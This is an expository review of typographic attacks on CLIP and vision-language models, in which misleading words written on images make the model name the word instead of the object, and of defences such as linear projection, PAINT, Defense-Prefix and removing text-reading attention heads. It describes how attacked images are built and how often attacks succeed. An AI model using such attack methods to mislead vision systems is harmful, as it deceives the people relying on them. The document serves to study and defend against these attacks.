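# Typographic attacks on CLIP and vision-language models after 2021, and the defences against them

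## What a typographic attack is and how it is measured

A typographic attack places a misleading, human-readable word (the attack word) in an image so that a computer vision model answers with that word instead of the thing shown. In a typical example from *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (Azuma and Matsui, 2023), a dog carries a yellow tag labelled "mouse", and the model classifies the dog as a mouse.

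The model in that example is CLIP, which OpenAI announced in January 2021. Developers have since built CLIP's image encoder, or encoders like it, into object detectors, image generators and chat models that answer questions about photographs, so a weakness in the encoder can affect those systems too.

### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a vector (a list of numbers) in a shared space, so we can measure how close a picture is to a sentence. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both networks from scratch on 400 million images from the internet and the text that came with them.

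CLIP is trained to match images with their captions. A batch of N image-caption pairs has N × N possible pairings, of which N are real. Training raises the cosine similarity of the real pairs (the cosine of the angle between the image and caption vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way) and lowers that of the other N² − N. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, which gives over a billion wrong pairings per batch. A CLIP-type encoder is any image encoder trained alongside a text encoder so that matching images and captions get similar vectors.

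Because this procedure does not fix a list of classes, the user can choose them when classifying a picture. The user puts each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}." and runs the sentences through the text encoder. CLIP picks the class whose text vector is closest to the image vector. This is called zero-shot classification because the model was not trained to sort pictures into those classes. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 object categories, CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy this way, matching the original ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled pictures.

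To turn closeness into probabilities, CLIP divides each cosine by a number τ, the temperature, and applies a softmax. For an image vector x and text vectors w₁ to wₙ, the probability of class i is

p(i) = exp(cos(x, wᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(x, wⱼ)/τ)

A small τ magnifies small differences. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and let training adjust it, but kept it from falling below 0.01.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that τ = 0.01, there are two classes, and a photo of a dog has a "mouse" label on it. The image vector has a cosine of 0.25 with "a photo of a dog" and 0.27 with "a photo of a mouse". Dividing by 0.01 gives 25 and 27, and the softmax gives "mouse" a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%. If the two cosines were swapped without the label, the answer would be "dog", also at 88%. A label that moves each cosine by only 0.02 can therefore reverse a confident answer.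 At τ = 0.07 the same cosines would give "mouse" only 57%, because the temperature affects the probabilities but not the order of the classes.

In a real example from *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025), a CLIP-type encoder scores a clock next to a note reading "taxi" as 12.4% clock and 87.6% taxi. At a temperature of 0.01, that split corresponds to a cosine gap of just under 0.02.

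These percentages depend on the options offered, because the softmax divides all the probability among them. Those options don't usually include "a dog with a label reading mouse", although the picture contains both a dog and the word "mouse". A high score for "mouse" means that the image vector lies closer to that sentence than to the sentence for "dog". The vector may still contain information about the dog, and if it didn't, a defence would have little to recover.

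### The discovery in 2021

Typographic attacks came out of research into what individual neurons in CLIP respond to. According to the credits of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to observe that it was learning to read. After the team found that CLIP was using text to classify images, Radford proposed typographic attacks as a line of research, and Chelsea Voss confirmed that they worked.

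These neurons are multimodal, meaning that they respond to a concept in whatever form it appears. One responds to photographs of spiders and of people in Spider-Man costume, to comic-book drawings of the character, and to an image of the written word "spider". For comparison, Goh and colleagues show a person-detecting neuron from an older image classifier, Inception v1, which responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings or text. If a neuron's activation rises both for a thing and for its name, later stages of the network can't distinguish the two from that activation alone. In an example from OpenAI's *multimodal neurons* announcement, a "finance" neuron responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and dollar signs written over a picture of a dog can make the model classify it as a piggy bank.

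The best-known demonstration used an apple with a paper label that read "iPod" (some later papers give it as "iPad") taped to it. The model answered "iPod", and Gizmodo reported that it was more confident in that wrong answer than it had been about the plain apple.

Attacks with taped paper don't show how often the trick works, so Goh and colleagues automated it by writing the attack text at the same eight positions on images from ImageNet's validation set. The model had correctly labelled one image a chihuahua, with only 17.5% probability, but with the text added it labelled the image a pizza, with 83.7% probability. They then tested selected attack texts on 1,000 images each, using a linear classifier fitted on CLIP's features instead of the zero-shot rule. The word "trash" changed the label of 95.4% of the images to "waste container", "shark" changed 62.2% to "great white shark", and "meow"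 changed 46.5% to "Siamese cat". The text covered between 7% and 9% of the pixels. They had picked these texts because they looked effective, so the rates don't represent the average attack.

"Meow" triggers a class whose name doesn't contain the word. The model therefore links the written word to what it is about, and doesn't simply match text in the picture to the list of options.

The usual explanation for why CLIP learns to read text in images is that photographs on the web often show things beside their names, such as a shop under its sign or a chocolate bar in its wrapper. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) propose this hypothesis in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, and it fits the training task of matching images to captions well. If a caption mentions a brand that is printed on the packet, reading the packet helps the model find the right caption, and nothing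 in the task penalises it for doing so.

They also tested whether the image encoder connects words and things without the text encoder. They rendered class names as black text on white images, encoded them, and found which word image was closest to each photograph. The correct word came first for 15.6% of photographs in Places365, a set of scenes, and 10.6% in ImageNet, where guessing would get well under 1%. This is far below ordinary zero-shot accuracy, but it shows that the encoder places a picture of the word "playground" near a photograph of a playground. The test can't establish that labelled objects in the training data are the reason.

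### From patches to answers

Goh and colleagues studied a CLIP model built on a convolutional network, the older standard design for images. Radford and colleagues also trained CLIP models built on a newer design, the vision transformer, and much of the later work on typographic attacks concerns these models. Understanding that work requires knowing a few parts of the vision transformer.

A vision transformer cuts the image into small squares and represents each one as a vector, called a patch token. ViT-B/32 uses squares 32 pixels wide, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 49 patch tokens. ViT-L/14 with 336-pixel input has 576. Another vector, the class token, summarizes the whole image. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and a linear projection then turns the class token into the image vector that CLIP compares with the text.

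Attention heads are the components of a layer that move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes weights over all the tokens, with higher weights for better matches. It then adds a weighted mixture of the tokens' contents to that token. Each layer has several heads running in parallel, and each matches tokens differently, in a way learned during training.

A word on a sticky note in one corner of a photograph occupies a few patches, but zero-shot classification uses only the class token. So the word can change the answer only if attention heads carry information about it from those patches to the class token, either directly or through other patches.

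A large vision-language model (LVLM) is a language model that receives the output of an image encoder and answers questions in text. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, 2023) describes the common arrangement as a variant of prefix-tuning, a technique that puts extra vectors in front of a language model's text input. In an LVLM, these vectors come from the image. A trained connecting layer converts the encoder's output, usually the patch tokens and not just the class token, into vectors the same size as the language model's word vectors. The language model then processes the image and the question as one sequence and writes its answer word by word.

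An LVLM generates its answer as text instead of choosing the label with the highest cosine similarity to the image. Its language model can, at least in principle, treat the written word as a fact about the scene ("a dog wearing a tag that reads mouse") and still answer "dog". But its information about the image comes only from the encoder, and some LVLMs use the encoders that typographic attacks fool most easily. For example, the models that Westerhoff and colleagues tested from LLaVA, a family of open LVLMs, all use a ViT-L/14 that OpenAI trained for CLIP.

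### Attacked images and test sets

There are two ways to make an attacked image. The easier one is to draw the word onto an existing picture by computer. Azuma and Matsui crop each image to 224 by 224 pixels and write on it the name of another class from the same dataset. They choose at random among three fonts, eight colours and any position that keeps the whole word visible. The letters are between 20 and 40 points in size, with a thin outline in a second colour. This method can turn any labelled dataset into an attack dataset of the same size, and Azuma and Matsui applied it to ten datasets.

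The other way is to write the word on paper, put it on or beside an object and photograph both. For their RTA-100 dataset, Azuma and Matsui chose combinations of tag colour, pen colour and lettering style in advance, then photographed the labelled objects from 10 centimetres to 2 metres away. A frisbee, for example, carries a tag that reads "pen".

Four sets of such photographs recur in this literature. The counts below come from Westerhoff and colleagues. PAINT refers both to a defence that Ilharco and colleagues published in 2022 and to the photographs that came with it.

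| Test set | Images | Objects | Attack words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materzyńska and colleagues | 180 | 20 | 8 |
| PAINT | 110 | 89 | 87 |
| RTA-100 (Azuma and Matsui) | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| SCAM (Westerhoff and colleagues) | 1,162 | 660 | 206 |

Azuma and Matsui count the first set as 171 images of 19 objects. Both counts give nine images per object, so one object was probably dropped. The two older sets are small either way, and a single photograph in PAINT accounts for almost a full percentage point of accuracy.

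SCAM is the most varied of the four. Nine people took the pictures with different phones, indoors and outdoors, and the attack words include phrases from road traffic such as "no left turn". Unlike the other three, SCAM has three versions of every photograph: one with the handwritten note, one with the note painted over in its own colour so that the writing disappears, and one with the same word put back digitally in a standard font. The first two differ only in the writing, so a drop in accuracy between them can't come from the sticky note itself or from the part of the scene it hides. The third version can be used to check whether digital overlays are a fair substitute for handwriting.

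### What the studies count

Three measures cover most of the results. Clean accuracy is how often the model gives the correct object label for images without an attack word. Accuracy under attack is how often it does so for images with an attack word. The text confusion rate is how often it answers with the attack word on those attacked images.

The text confusion rate can't be calculated from a model's accuracy on clean and attacked images. When Azuma and Matsui wrote wrong class names on ImageNet pictures, the accuracy of an unmodified CLIP fell from 62.0% to 39.1%. The model was therefore wrong on about 61% of the attacked images, but it had been wrong on 38% before the text was added. Some of the errors on attacked images could be ordinary mistakes, or the result of letters covering part of the object, rather than the model choosing the written word. The success rate that Goh and colleagues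 reported in 2021 is similar to the text confusion rate, except that they didn't count an attack as successful if the model had already chosen the attack class for the clean image.

Some tests offer a model only two options, the object's name and the attack word, so every wrong answer is the attack word. Westerhoff and colleagues test CLIP-type encoders this way, and they ask LVLMs what the image depicts, with the same two names as options (a) and (b). A model that picked at random would score 50%. Azuma and Matsui instead offer all the object and tag names in the set, so a wrong answer can be something other than the attack word.

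Such choices affect the scores. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 scores 47.2% on RTA-100 in Azuma and Matsui's tests and 51.4% on the same photographs in those of Westerhoff and colleagues, who also average over 32 sentence templates instead of using one. A four-point difference between two papers may therefore have nothing to do with robustness, so comparisons are safest within a single study.

All three measures concern naming objects. A model that had lost the ability to read could do very well on them, because an attack word would be a meaningless pattern for it. Checking whether a defence has damaged reading requires a separate test, such as having the model recognise words cropped from photographs.

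## Trained defences for CLIP, from linear projection to Defense-Prefix

A defence can work without replacing CLIP's encoder only if an object can still be separated from the words written on it in the image vector. Materzyńska and colleagues tested how far the two are blended. When they matched photographs to pictures of words, the right word came first far more often than chance, which suggests some blending. A second test suggests that the blending is incomplete. They rendered 20,000 strings of random letters as images, and CLIP found the matching string among the text vectors of all 20,000 for 61.8% of the images, against 76.4% when the strings were real words.

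Random strings have no meaning, and most of these probably never appeared in the photographs CLIP was trained on, so CLIP must represent spelling at least partly independently of meaning. Some directions in its vector space may therefore encode mostly spelling and others mostly appearance, and a defence could discard the spelling directions.

### Projecting the writing away

The defence that Materzyńska and colleagues built on this idea leaves both encoders as they are. It multiplies every image vector and every text vector by a learned matrix W before comparing them. Each training example has five parts:

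- a photograph from ImageNet
- its class name as text ("an image of a ...")
- a picture of some other string on a white background
- that string as text
- the photograph with the string written on it

Half of the strings are English words and half are random letters.

Three pairs in this set share an object: the clean photograph with the written-on one, and each of those with the class name. Three pairs share a string: the picture of the string with its text, and the written-on photograph with each of those. Every pair gets the same kind of loss as in CLIP's own training, which is low when true partners lie closer together than mismatched ones. With L_object as the sum of the first three losses and L_writing as the sum of the other three, the two training objectives are

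L_forget = L_object − L_writing + γ‖I − WWᵀ‖

L_spell = L_writing − L_object + γ‖I − WWᵀ‖

Minimising L_forget gives a "forget to spell" matrix, which brings a labelled dog close to an unlabelled one and separates the label from its text. Minimising L_spell, which has the opposite signs, gives a "learn to spell" matrix. The final version of "forget to spell" kept all three object losses but only one writing loss, while "learn to spell" kept all three writing losses and only one object loss.

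The last term, weighted by γ = 0.5, is a penalty on W, which has k rows of 512 numbers. WWᵀ holds the dot products between those rows, so the penalty is zero when every row has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others. Such a matrix keeps k directions of the original space undistorted and discards the rest. With k = 512, it would only rotate the space and leave every similarity unchanged, so the defence needs a smaller k. The best results came with k = 64 for spelling and k = 256 for forgetting.

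Without the penalty, accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures under "forget to spell" was 12.9% instead of 50.4%. The matrix also got worse at matching a photograph with writing on it to its clean version (23.5% instead of 97.8%), although the objective rewards this. This is probably because the objective subtracts L_writing, so an unconstrained W can keep lowering the total by pushing the writing pairs apart, even if this makes other results worse.

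*Aligning Visual Contrastive learning models via Preference Optimization* (Afzali, Khodabandeh and colleagues, 2024) gives a bound that helps explain the role of the penalty. For a unit-length image vector x and text vector y, W changes the dot product by xᵀ(WᵀW − I)y, which can't exceed ‖WᵀW − I‖. If W is unconstrained, this bound can be arbitrarily large. The penalty prevents a collapse, but it doesn't guarantee that ordinary accuracy survives, because even a perfect projection from 512 dimensions to 256 has a bound of 1, and a shift of 0.02 can reverse an answer.

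The effect on ImageNet pictures was as follows (all figures in per cent):

| Test | CLIP | Forget to spell | Learn to spell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 56.72 | 50.37 | 0.19 |
| Accuracy with a string written on the picture | 33.04 | 40.62 | 0.13 |
| Matching a picture of a real word to its text | 76.27 | 1.39 | 91.89 |

The last column is the best evidence that CLIP's representation of spelling can be separated from its representation of objects. Sixty-four of the 512 dimensions match words better than the full vector does, and they contain almost no information about objects. The separation is less complete in the other direction, since removing the ability to read lowered clean accuracy by six points. The discarded directions may have contained both kinds of information, or 256 dimensions may be too few for 1,000 object classes. The published ablations don't distinguish between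 these explanations.

On the paper's photographs of objects with handwritten labels, "forget to spell" raised accuracy from 49.4% to 77.2%. That gain of 27.8 points compares with 7.6 on ImageNet pictures with drawn strings, even though the only text in W's training images was drawn. The photographs show only 20 objects with 8 attack words, which makes classification easier than choosing among 1,000 classes.

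Materzyńska and colleagues also checked what the projections keep by generating images with VQGAN+CLIP, which starts from a random image and adjusts it until its CLIP vector is close to that of a prompt. With plain CLIP, the resulting images often contain the prompt as written text, such as the letters "peas" among the peas. The researchers applied each projection W to both the image and prompt vectors, generated images for 1,000 real words and 1,000 nonsense strings, and ran text-recognition software on the results. They counted a detection if the word filled more than a tenth of the image and shared at least two letters with the prompt. "Learn to spell" produced detectable text about 25 percentage points more often than plain CLIP and about 55 points more often than "forget to spell". The "forget to spell" images still contained some text-like texture and a few letters from the prompts.

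### PAINT: averaging old and new weights

A more obvious defence is to train CLIP on attacked images with the correct labels, but a model fine-tuned this way can lose accuracy on everything outside the new training set. In *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) proposed PAINT, a method for limiting this loss. They designed it for any task on which CLIP does poorly and used typographic attacks as one of their case studies.

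PAINT has two steps. The first fine-tunes the model on the task that needs fixing. The second mixes each weight of the fine-tuned model with the same weight of the original:

θ_patch = (1 − α)θ_zs + αθ_ft

Here θ_zs are the original (zero-shot) weights, θ_ft are the fine-tuned ones, and α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.35, a weight that moved from 0.40 to 0.60 during fine-tuning ends up at 0.47. The merged network is the same size as the original, so it needs no more compute to run.

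Averaging is useful because, as α increases, accuracy on the new task rises well before accuracy on the old tasks falls much. An online demonstration by Ilharco and colleagues uses MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, as the new task and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, as the task to preserve. Setting α to about 0.25 raises accuracy on the digits by around 50 points, with a negligible loss on the photographs.

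For typographic attacks, they fine-tuned on pictures with wrong labels drawn on them and tested on real photographs, giving the model two options to choose from. With the ViT-L/14 encoder, accuracy on those photographs rose by 41 points, while ImageNet accuracy fell by less than one. The method worked less well on smaller models, which affects the comparison below.

### Defense-Prefix: changing the text instead of the image

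Azuma and Matsui's method, Defense-Prefix, changes only the text input to CLIP. It adds one invented word to the prompt, just before the class name, so that "a photo of a dog" becomes "a photo of a [DP] dog". CLIP's text encoder turns each word of a prompt into a vector before processing the sentence. The vector for [DP] starts out random, and training changes only this vector, leaving both encoders frozen.

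Changing the text vectors can counter an attack on the image because zero-shot classification only compares the image vector with text vectors. The text vector for "a photo of a mouse" is close to the vectors for pictures of mice and also to those for pictures of the word "mouse". A prefix that weakens the association with the written word while preserving the one with the animal would remove most of the attack word's advantage.

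The invented example of the dog with a "mouse" label, with cosines of 0.25 for "dog" and 0.27 for "mouse", shows how this could work. A cosine is a sum of contributions from different directions in the space. If directions that encode writing contribute 0.07 to the cosine for "mouse", and the prefix cuts this to 0.03, the cosine drops to 0.23. The cosine for "dog" stays at 0.25, so the answer becomes "dog".

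Training uses pairs of images, each consisting of an original and a copy with a wrong class name written on it. The pictures come from a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The defence loss is the usual classification loss on the attacked copy, computed with the prefixed class names:

L₀ = −log p(correct class | attacked image, prefixed names)

Used alone, this loss could distort the class names until they no longer fitted ordinary pictures. Azuma and Matsui therefore add an identity loss, which compares CLIP's answers on the original image with and without the prefix. If p¹ⱼ is the probability of class j without it and p²ⱼ the probability with it, the loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another:

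L₁ = Σⱼ p¹ⱼ log(p¹ⱼ / p²ⱼ)

The total loss is L = L₀ + λL₁, with λ = 3. Dropping the identity loss reduced average clean accuracy from 60.9% to 55.4%, but results were similar for every value of λ tested between 2 and 4. λ = 4 did slightly better than the chosen value of 3 on clean, synthetic and real images.

The position of the token matters more. Accuracy on real attacked photographs was 64.5% with the token directly before the class name, 63.1% with it at the start of the sentence, and 55.7% with it at the end. One possible reason is that CLIP's text encoder processes each word using only the words before it, so a token after the class name can't affect how that name is encoded. Adding more tokens hurt performance, and with three, clean accuracy fell to 47.3%.

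### How the three compared in 2023

Azuma and Matsui tested all three defences on the same encoder, the small ViT-B/32. They used the projection matrix published by Materzyńska and colleagues, and retrained PAINT with α = 0.35 on the same 100 ImageNet classes they used for Defense-Prefix. The clean and synthetic columns below are averages over ten datasets, and the last column is an average over three sets of real photographs.

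| Method | Clean | Synthetic attack | Real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no defence | 61.55 | 34.59 | 46.82 |
| Projection ("forget to spell") | 49.50 | 37.44 | 63.61 |
| PAINT | 59.63 | 49.93 | 55.00 |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.91 | 44.20 | 64.52 |

These figures come from one early encoder. Later papers use them mainly as a baseline to beat, but they still show where each method was weak.

The projection lowered clean accuracy by 12 points, twice the drop that Materzyńska and colleagues found on ImageNet. The loss was concentrated in datasets with fine distinctions between classes. Accuracy fell from 84.1% to 55.0% on Food101, which contains photographs of dishes, and from 58.7% to 40.3% on a set of car models. On these two datasets and a set of aircraft types, CLIP under attack was less accurate with the projection than without it. ImageNet has few classes for particular dishes or car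 models, so training the matrix on it did little to preserve the directions that distinguish them.

PAINT was the best of the three on synthetic attacks but gained only eight points on real photographs. Azuma and Matsui conclude that Defense-Prefix is more robust to changes in the appearance of text. This is plausible because both methods trained on computer-drawn letters, and PAINT adjusts the whole image encoder to them. But PAINT's gain here is far below the 41 points that Ilharco and colleagues reported. Azuma and Matsui used a smaller encoder and different training data, and their model had to choose among all the object and tag names instead of two options. The table is therefore a poor guide to how well PAINT can work on a large encoder.

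Defense-Prefix leads on real photographs by less than a point, and the lead depends on the averaging method. The last column weights sets of 171, 110 and 1,000 images equally. The projection did best on the first set (77.8% against 71.9%), which Materzyńska and colleagues had collected themselves, and Defense-Prefix did best on the other two. Across all 1,281 photographs, Defense-Prefix got about 773 right and the projection about 770. The main difference between them is in clean accuracy, where Defense-Prefix lost 0.6 points on average.

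Undefended CLIP gets about 601 of those photographs right. Defense-Prefix does not change the image vector, so for the photographs it corrects, that vector must already have contained enough information to identify the object. The attack word had outweighed that information without erasing it. About 40% of the photographs were still misclassified, and we can't tell from this result whether their vectors lacked the information or the prefix failed to use it.

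### Object detectors built on CLIP

Azuma and Matsui also tried Defense-Prefix on RegionCLIP, an object detector whose image encoder is a further-trained version of CLIP's. RegionCLIP compares regions of an image with the text vectors of class names, so the prefix can go into its prompts. They trained the prefix on a CLIP model with a matching architecture and used it in RegionCLIP without further training.

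RegionCLIP was tested on COCO, a standard detection dataset, with wrong names written inside the boxes around objects. Even when it received the correct boxes and only had to name the contents, its AP50 fell from 65.5 to 25.0, so its extra training had not removed CLIP's weakness. AP50 measures detection accuracy from 0 to 100 and accepts a box if it overlaps the true one by at least half. Defense-Prefix raised the attacked score to 41.0 and left the clean score at 65.6.

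The prefix helped less when the system had to find the boxes itself. In that setting, the attack reduced the score from 29.6 to 11.0, and the prefix raised it only to 14.4. On LVIS, a dataset with many more categories, the attack reduced the score from 50.2 to 31.9 when the system was given the correct boxes. The prefix raised it to 38.1, recovering about a third of the loss.

### An adjustable projection

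Afzali and colleagues later adapted preference optimisation, a technique for training chatbots on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For an attacked image, the preferred answer is the object's name and the rejected one is the attack word. The text encoder stays fixed, and training moves the image vector along the difference between the two answers' text vectors. A second loss keeps answers on clean images close to the original model's, much as the identity loss does in Defense-Prefix. The three variants averaged 65.4% to 67.5% accuracy on the real photographs, slightly above Defense-Prefix. On ImageNetV2, a newer test set for the ImageNet classes, the variant that did best under attack raised accuracy on attacked images from 33.2% to 50.4% and lowered accuracy on clean images from 54.2% to 53.2%.

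In a separate experiment they trained only a matrix W on top of CLIP, as Materzyńska and colleagues had, but kept all the dimensions. Any such matrix factors into W = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations (possibly with a reflection) and the diagonal matrix Σ holds a scaling factor for each direction. Raising these factors to a power t gives

W_t = UΣᵗVᵀ

Setting t = 1 gives the trained defence. Setting t = 0 makes every factor 1, which restores CLIP's original similarities. Larger values of t favour the object's name and negative values favour the attack word, so a user could choose between recognising objects and reading text without retraining.

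Afzali and colleagues found a trade-off between reading and object recognition. Part of this trade-off comes from the test itself, because the model gives only one answer per attacked image and so can't name both the word and the object.

### What each defence requires

*Dyslexify* (2025) points out that all of these methods need gradient-based training on images with added text, which its own defence avoids. The trained methods differ in what has to change after training, which matters for a search engine with millions of stored image vectors. PAINT changes the encoder, so the operator must re-encode every image. The projection needs only one matrix multiplication per stored vector. Defense-Prefix changes only the query.

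Defense-Prefix also offers the simplest way to recover lost reading ability. Leaving its token out of the prompt restores CLIP exactly, including its ability to match written words. With linear projection, an operator can keep the original vectors beside the projected ones, but this takes more storage. This comparison does not show how much reading ability PAINT loses, because Azuma and Matsui measured object recognition and not reading.

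Defense-Prefix needs a class name to put its prefix before. *QuISE* (2026), a defence for models that answer in free text, identifies this as the main limit on where Defense-Prefix can be used. LVLMs don't use CLIP's text encoder, so there is no list of prompts to modify. The linear projection is also a poor fit for most LVLMs, because it acts on the final image vector and they use the patch tokens instead. PAINT does alter the patch tokens, but only as a side effect of training the encoder to classify whole images.

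## The attention heads that carry written words, and switching them off

The linear projection, PAINT and Defense-Prefix all correct CLIP's answers without identifying the parts of the encoder that read text. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues looked for those parts to switch them off. Since a written word reaches the class token only through attention heads, switching off the heads that carry it should keep the word out of the image vector and leave most of the encoder's other abilities intact.

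### Where reading appears in the network

Hufe and colleagues began with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a network's internal vectors. If a probe can predict something from a vector, the vector contains that information in an easily accessible form. The team wrote wrong class names at random positions on pictures from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. At every layer, they trained one probe on the class token to predict the object and another to predict the attack word. They tested five vision transformers from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, ranging from ViT-B with 144 attention heads to ViT-bigG with 576.

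The object probe improved gradually from layer to layer. The word probe did poorly in the early layers, then improved sharply in the second half of the network and passed 99% accuracy at the last layer of every model. Park, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models*, found a similar contrast during training. Understanding of image content develops gradually from the start, while the ability to read appears abruptly and late.

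Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP, a small network that processes every token separately. Probe accuracy rose after the attention step and tended to fall after the MLP, so Hufe and colleagues searched only among the heads.

### Choosing which heads to remove

To find candidates, they measured how much each head looks at text. Let Aₜ(x) be the weight that a head gives to patch t when it updates the class token for image x, and let M be the set of patches that contain writing. The typographic attention score of the head is

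T = Σₓ ( Σ_{t in M} Aₜ(x) / Σₜ Aₜ(x) )

The fraction is the share of the head's attention to patches that falls on the writing, and the outer sum runs over all images. The researchers took 10,000 photographs with little text in them and wrote words across the bottom two rows of patches, so they knew M exactly. In a grid of 14 by 14 patches, a head that spread its attention evenly would put a seventh of it on those two rows. Most heads in ViT-B did not attend especially to the text. A few scored more than two standard deviations above the mean, all in the second half of the network. The word probe's accuracy began to rise steeply only after the layers that contain these heads.

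A high score shows that a head looks at text, but not that removing it would help. The procedure for choosing heads therefore tests each one:

1. Rank all heads by T, and start with the highest.
2. Ablate the next head together with those already chosen.
3. If accuracy on attacked images does not improve, skip the head. Stop after ten skips in a row.
4. If it does improve, keep the head, unless clean accuracy is now a percentage point or more below the original model's. In that case, stop.

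The search is greedy, so it never reconsiders an earlier choice and can miss a pair of heads whose removal helps only when both are removed. The ablation zeroes only what a head adds to the class token, and the head still updates the patch tokens.

Hufe and colleagues also tested whether the chosen heads cause the wrong answers. A head's attention weights add up to 1, including the weight the class token gives to itself. They fixed that weight at a value α and rescaled the weights on the patches to add up to 1 − α. If a head gives 0.4 to the class token and 0.45 and 0.15 to two patches, setting α to 0.8 reduces the patch weights to 0.15 and 0.05. At α = 1, the head takes nothing from the image patches. Raising α in the chosen heads made the attack word less likely to win, and lowering it made the attack more effective. This is stronger evidence than the probes, because a probe can detect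 information the model never uses.

The highest-scoring head in ViT-B seems to make a similar adjustment by itself. It gives more weight to the patches when an image contains text, and more to the class token when it doesn't. Some clean ImageNet-100 images also triggered it, and these turned out to contain watermarks or copyright tags.

### What the removal gains and costs

The table shows accuracy in per cent for the five encoders. "Blurred" is a simpler defence that Hufe and colleagues tried for comparison, in which a text detector finds any writing and a filter blurs it before the picture is passed to CLIP. In the reading test, CLIP has to choose the right word from a short list for each image in IIIT5K, a set of word images.

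| Encoder | Heads removed | Attacked ImageNet-100, no defence | Dyslexify | Blurred | Reading, no defence | Reading, Dyslexify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 | 55.5 | 25.0 |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 | 65.8 | 35.5 |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 63.5 | 51.3 |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 | 65.1 | 51.4 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 | 74.8 | 54.5 |

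Removing at most 10.1% of the attention heads raised accuracy under attack by 17 to 22 points (22.06 for ViT-G). Clean accuracy on ImageNet-100 rose by 0.6 points in ViT-B and fell by less than a point in the other four models. The largest losses on other datasets were in ViT-L, which dropped 1.7 points on aircraft types and 1.2 on dishes.

The drop in reading ability is much larger. ViT-B and ViT-L lost about 30 points, roughly half their ability on this test, and *Dyslexify* recommends the altered models only where the risk of manipulation outweighs the benefit of reading text. ViT-H still recognised half the words, so written words must also reach the class token by routes other than the removed heads.

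Blurring the text found by a detector beat Dyslexify on all five encoders and kept clean accuracy within 0.3 points of the original, so it is a serious alternative for anyone who only wants better answers. But the comparison used words drawn in Times New Roman, Georgia and Arial, which a text detector should find easily, and not handwritten notes. Blurring also requires running the detector on every image, whereas an operator removes the heads only once.

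On ViT-L, Dyslexify did better than Defense-Prefix on two of the three sets of attack photographs, RTA-100 (71.0% against 62.2%) and PAINT (76.4% against 71.8%). Defense-Prefix did far better on the third, from Materzyńska and colleagues (82.8% against 60.6%), but that set is much smaller than RTA-100. Across all three sets, which total 1,290 photographs, Dyslexify got about 903 right and Defense-Prefix about 850, compared with 703 for the undefended model. On clean pictures, Defense-Prefix was ahead on ImageNet-100, which it had been trained on, and slightly ahead on dishes, but it lost 3.4 points on aircraft, while Dyslexify lost 1.7.

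Hufe and colleagues also applied the method to WhyLesionCLIP, a version of ViT-L for diagnosing skin lesions. Wrong labels written on the pictures reduced accuracy on a melanoma test from 84.1% to 62.1%, and removing heads raised it to 81.4%. The defence helped less on two datasets with seven or eight possible diagnoses. On one of these, HAM10k, the attack lowered accuracy by 16 points and the defence recovered 5.

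### Scoring what a head transmits

The attention score is an incomplete measure because a head can attend to a patch without passing on much of its content. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) therefore measured attention and content together in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*.

A head's output is a mixture of the patches' contents, in which patch j has the attention weight Aⱼ. Choose a direction u in the head's output space, and let Vⱼ be the amount of patch j's content that lies along u. The head's output along u is then F = Σⱼ AⱼVⱼ. To see how much a patch contributes, Liu and colleagues took the derivative of F with respect to sⱼ, the patch's attention score before the softmax:

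∂F/∂sⱼ = Aⱼ(Vⱼ − F)

The result is positive if the patch carries more of u than the head's output does, because more attention to that patch would then strengthen u. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patch with writing has a weight of 0.2 and content of 5, while two other patches each have a weight of 0.4 and content of 1. Then F = 1.8. The result is 0.2 × (5 − 1.8) = 0.64 for the written patch and −0.32 for each of the others. Attention weights alone would understate the text's contribution, since the written patch has the lowest weight but supplies more than half of the head's output along u.

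Researchers usually find meaningful directions by training another model on the network's activations. Liu and colleagues instead drew 16 random directions for every dimension of the head. If one random direction has probability p of isolating the writing, at least one of K directions does so with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. If p is 1%, 299 directions give a 95% chance. Liu and colleagues argue that p is much higher within a single head than in the whole layer, because a head has fewer dimensions and contains fewer unrelated concepts that could interfere.

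For every direction, they averaged the positive attributions over the patches with writing, giving m⁺, and over the other patches, giving m⁻. The normalised text score is

nTAS = m⁺ / (m⁺ + m⁻)

The score runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning no preference. Each head's score is the mean over all its random directions and over 1,280 images with words added at the edges. This averaging weakens the link to the probability argument, which guarantees one good direction but implies little about the mean across all directions.

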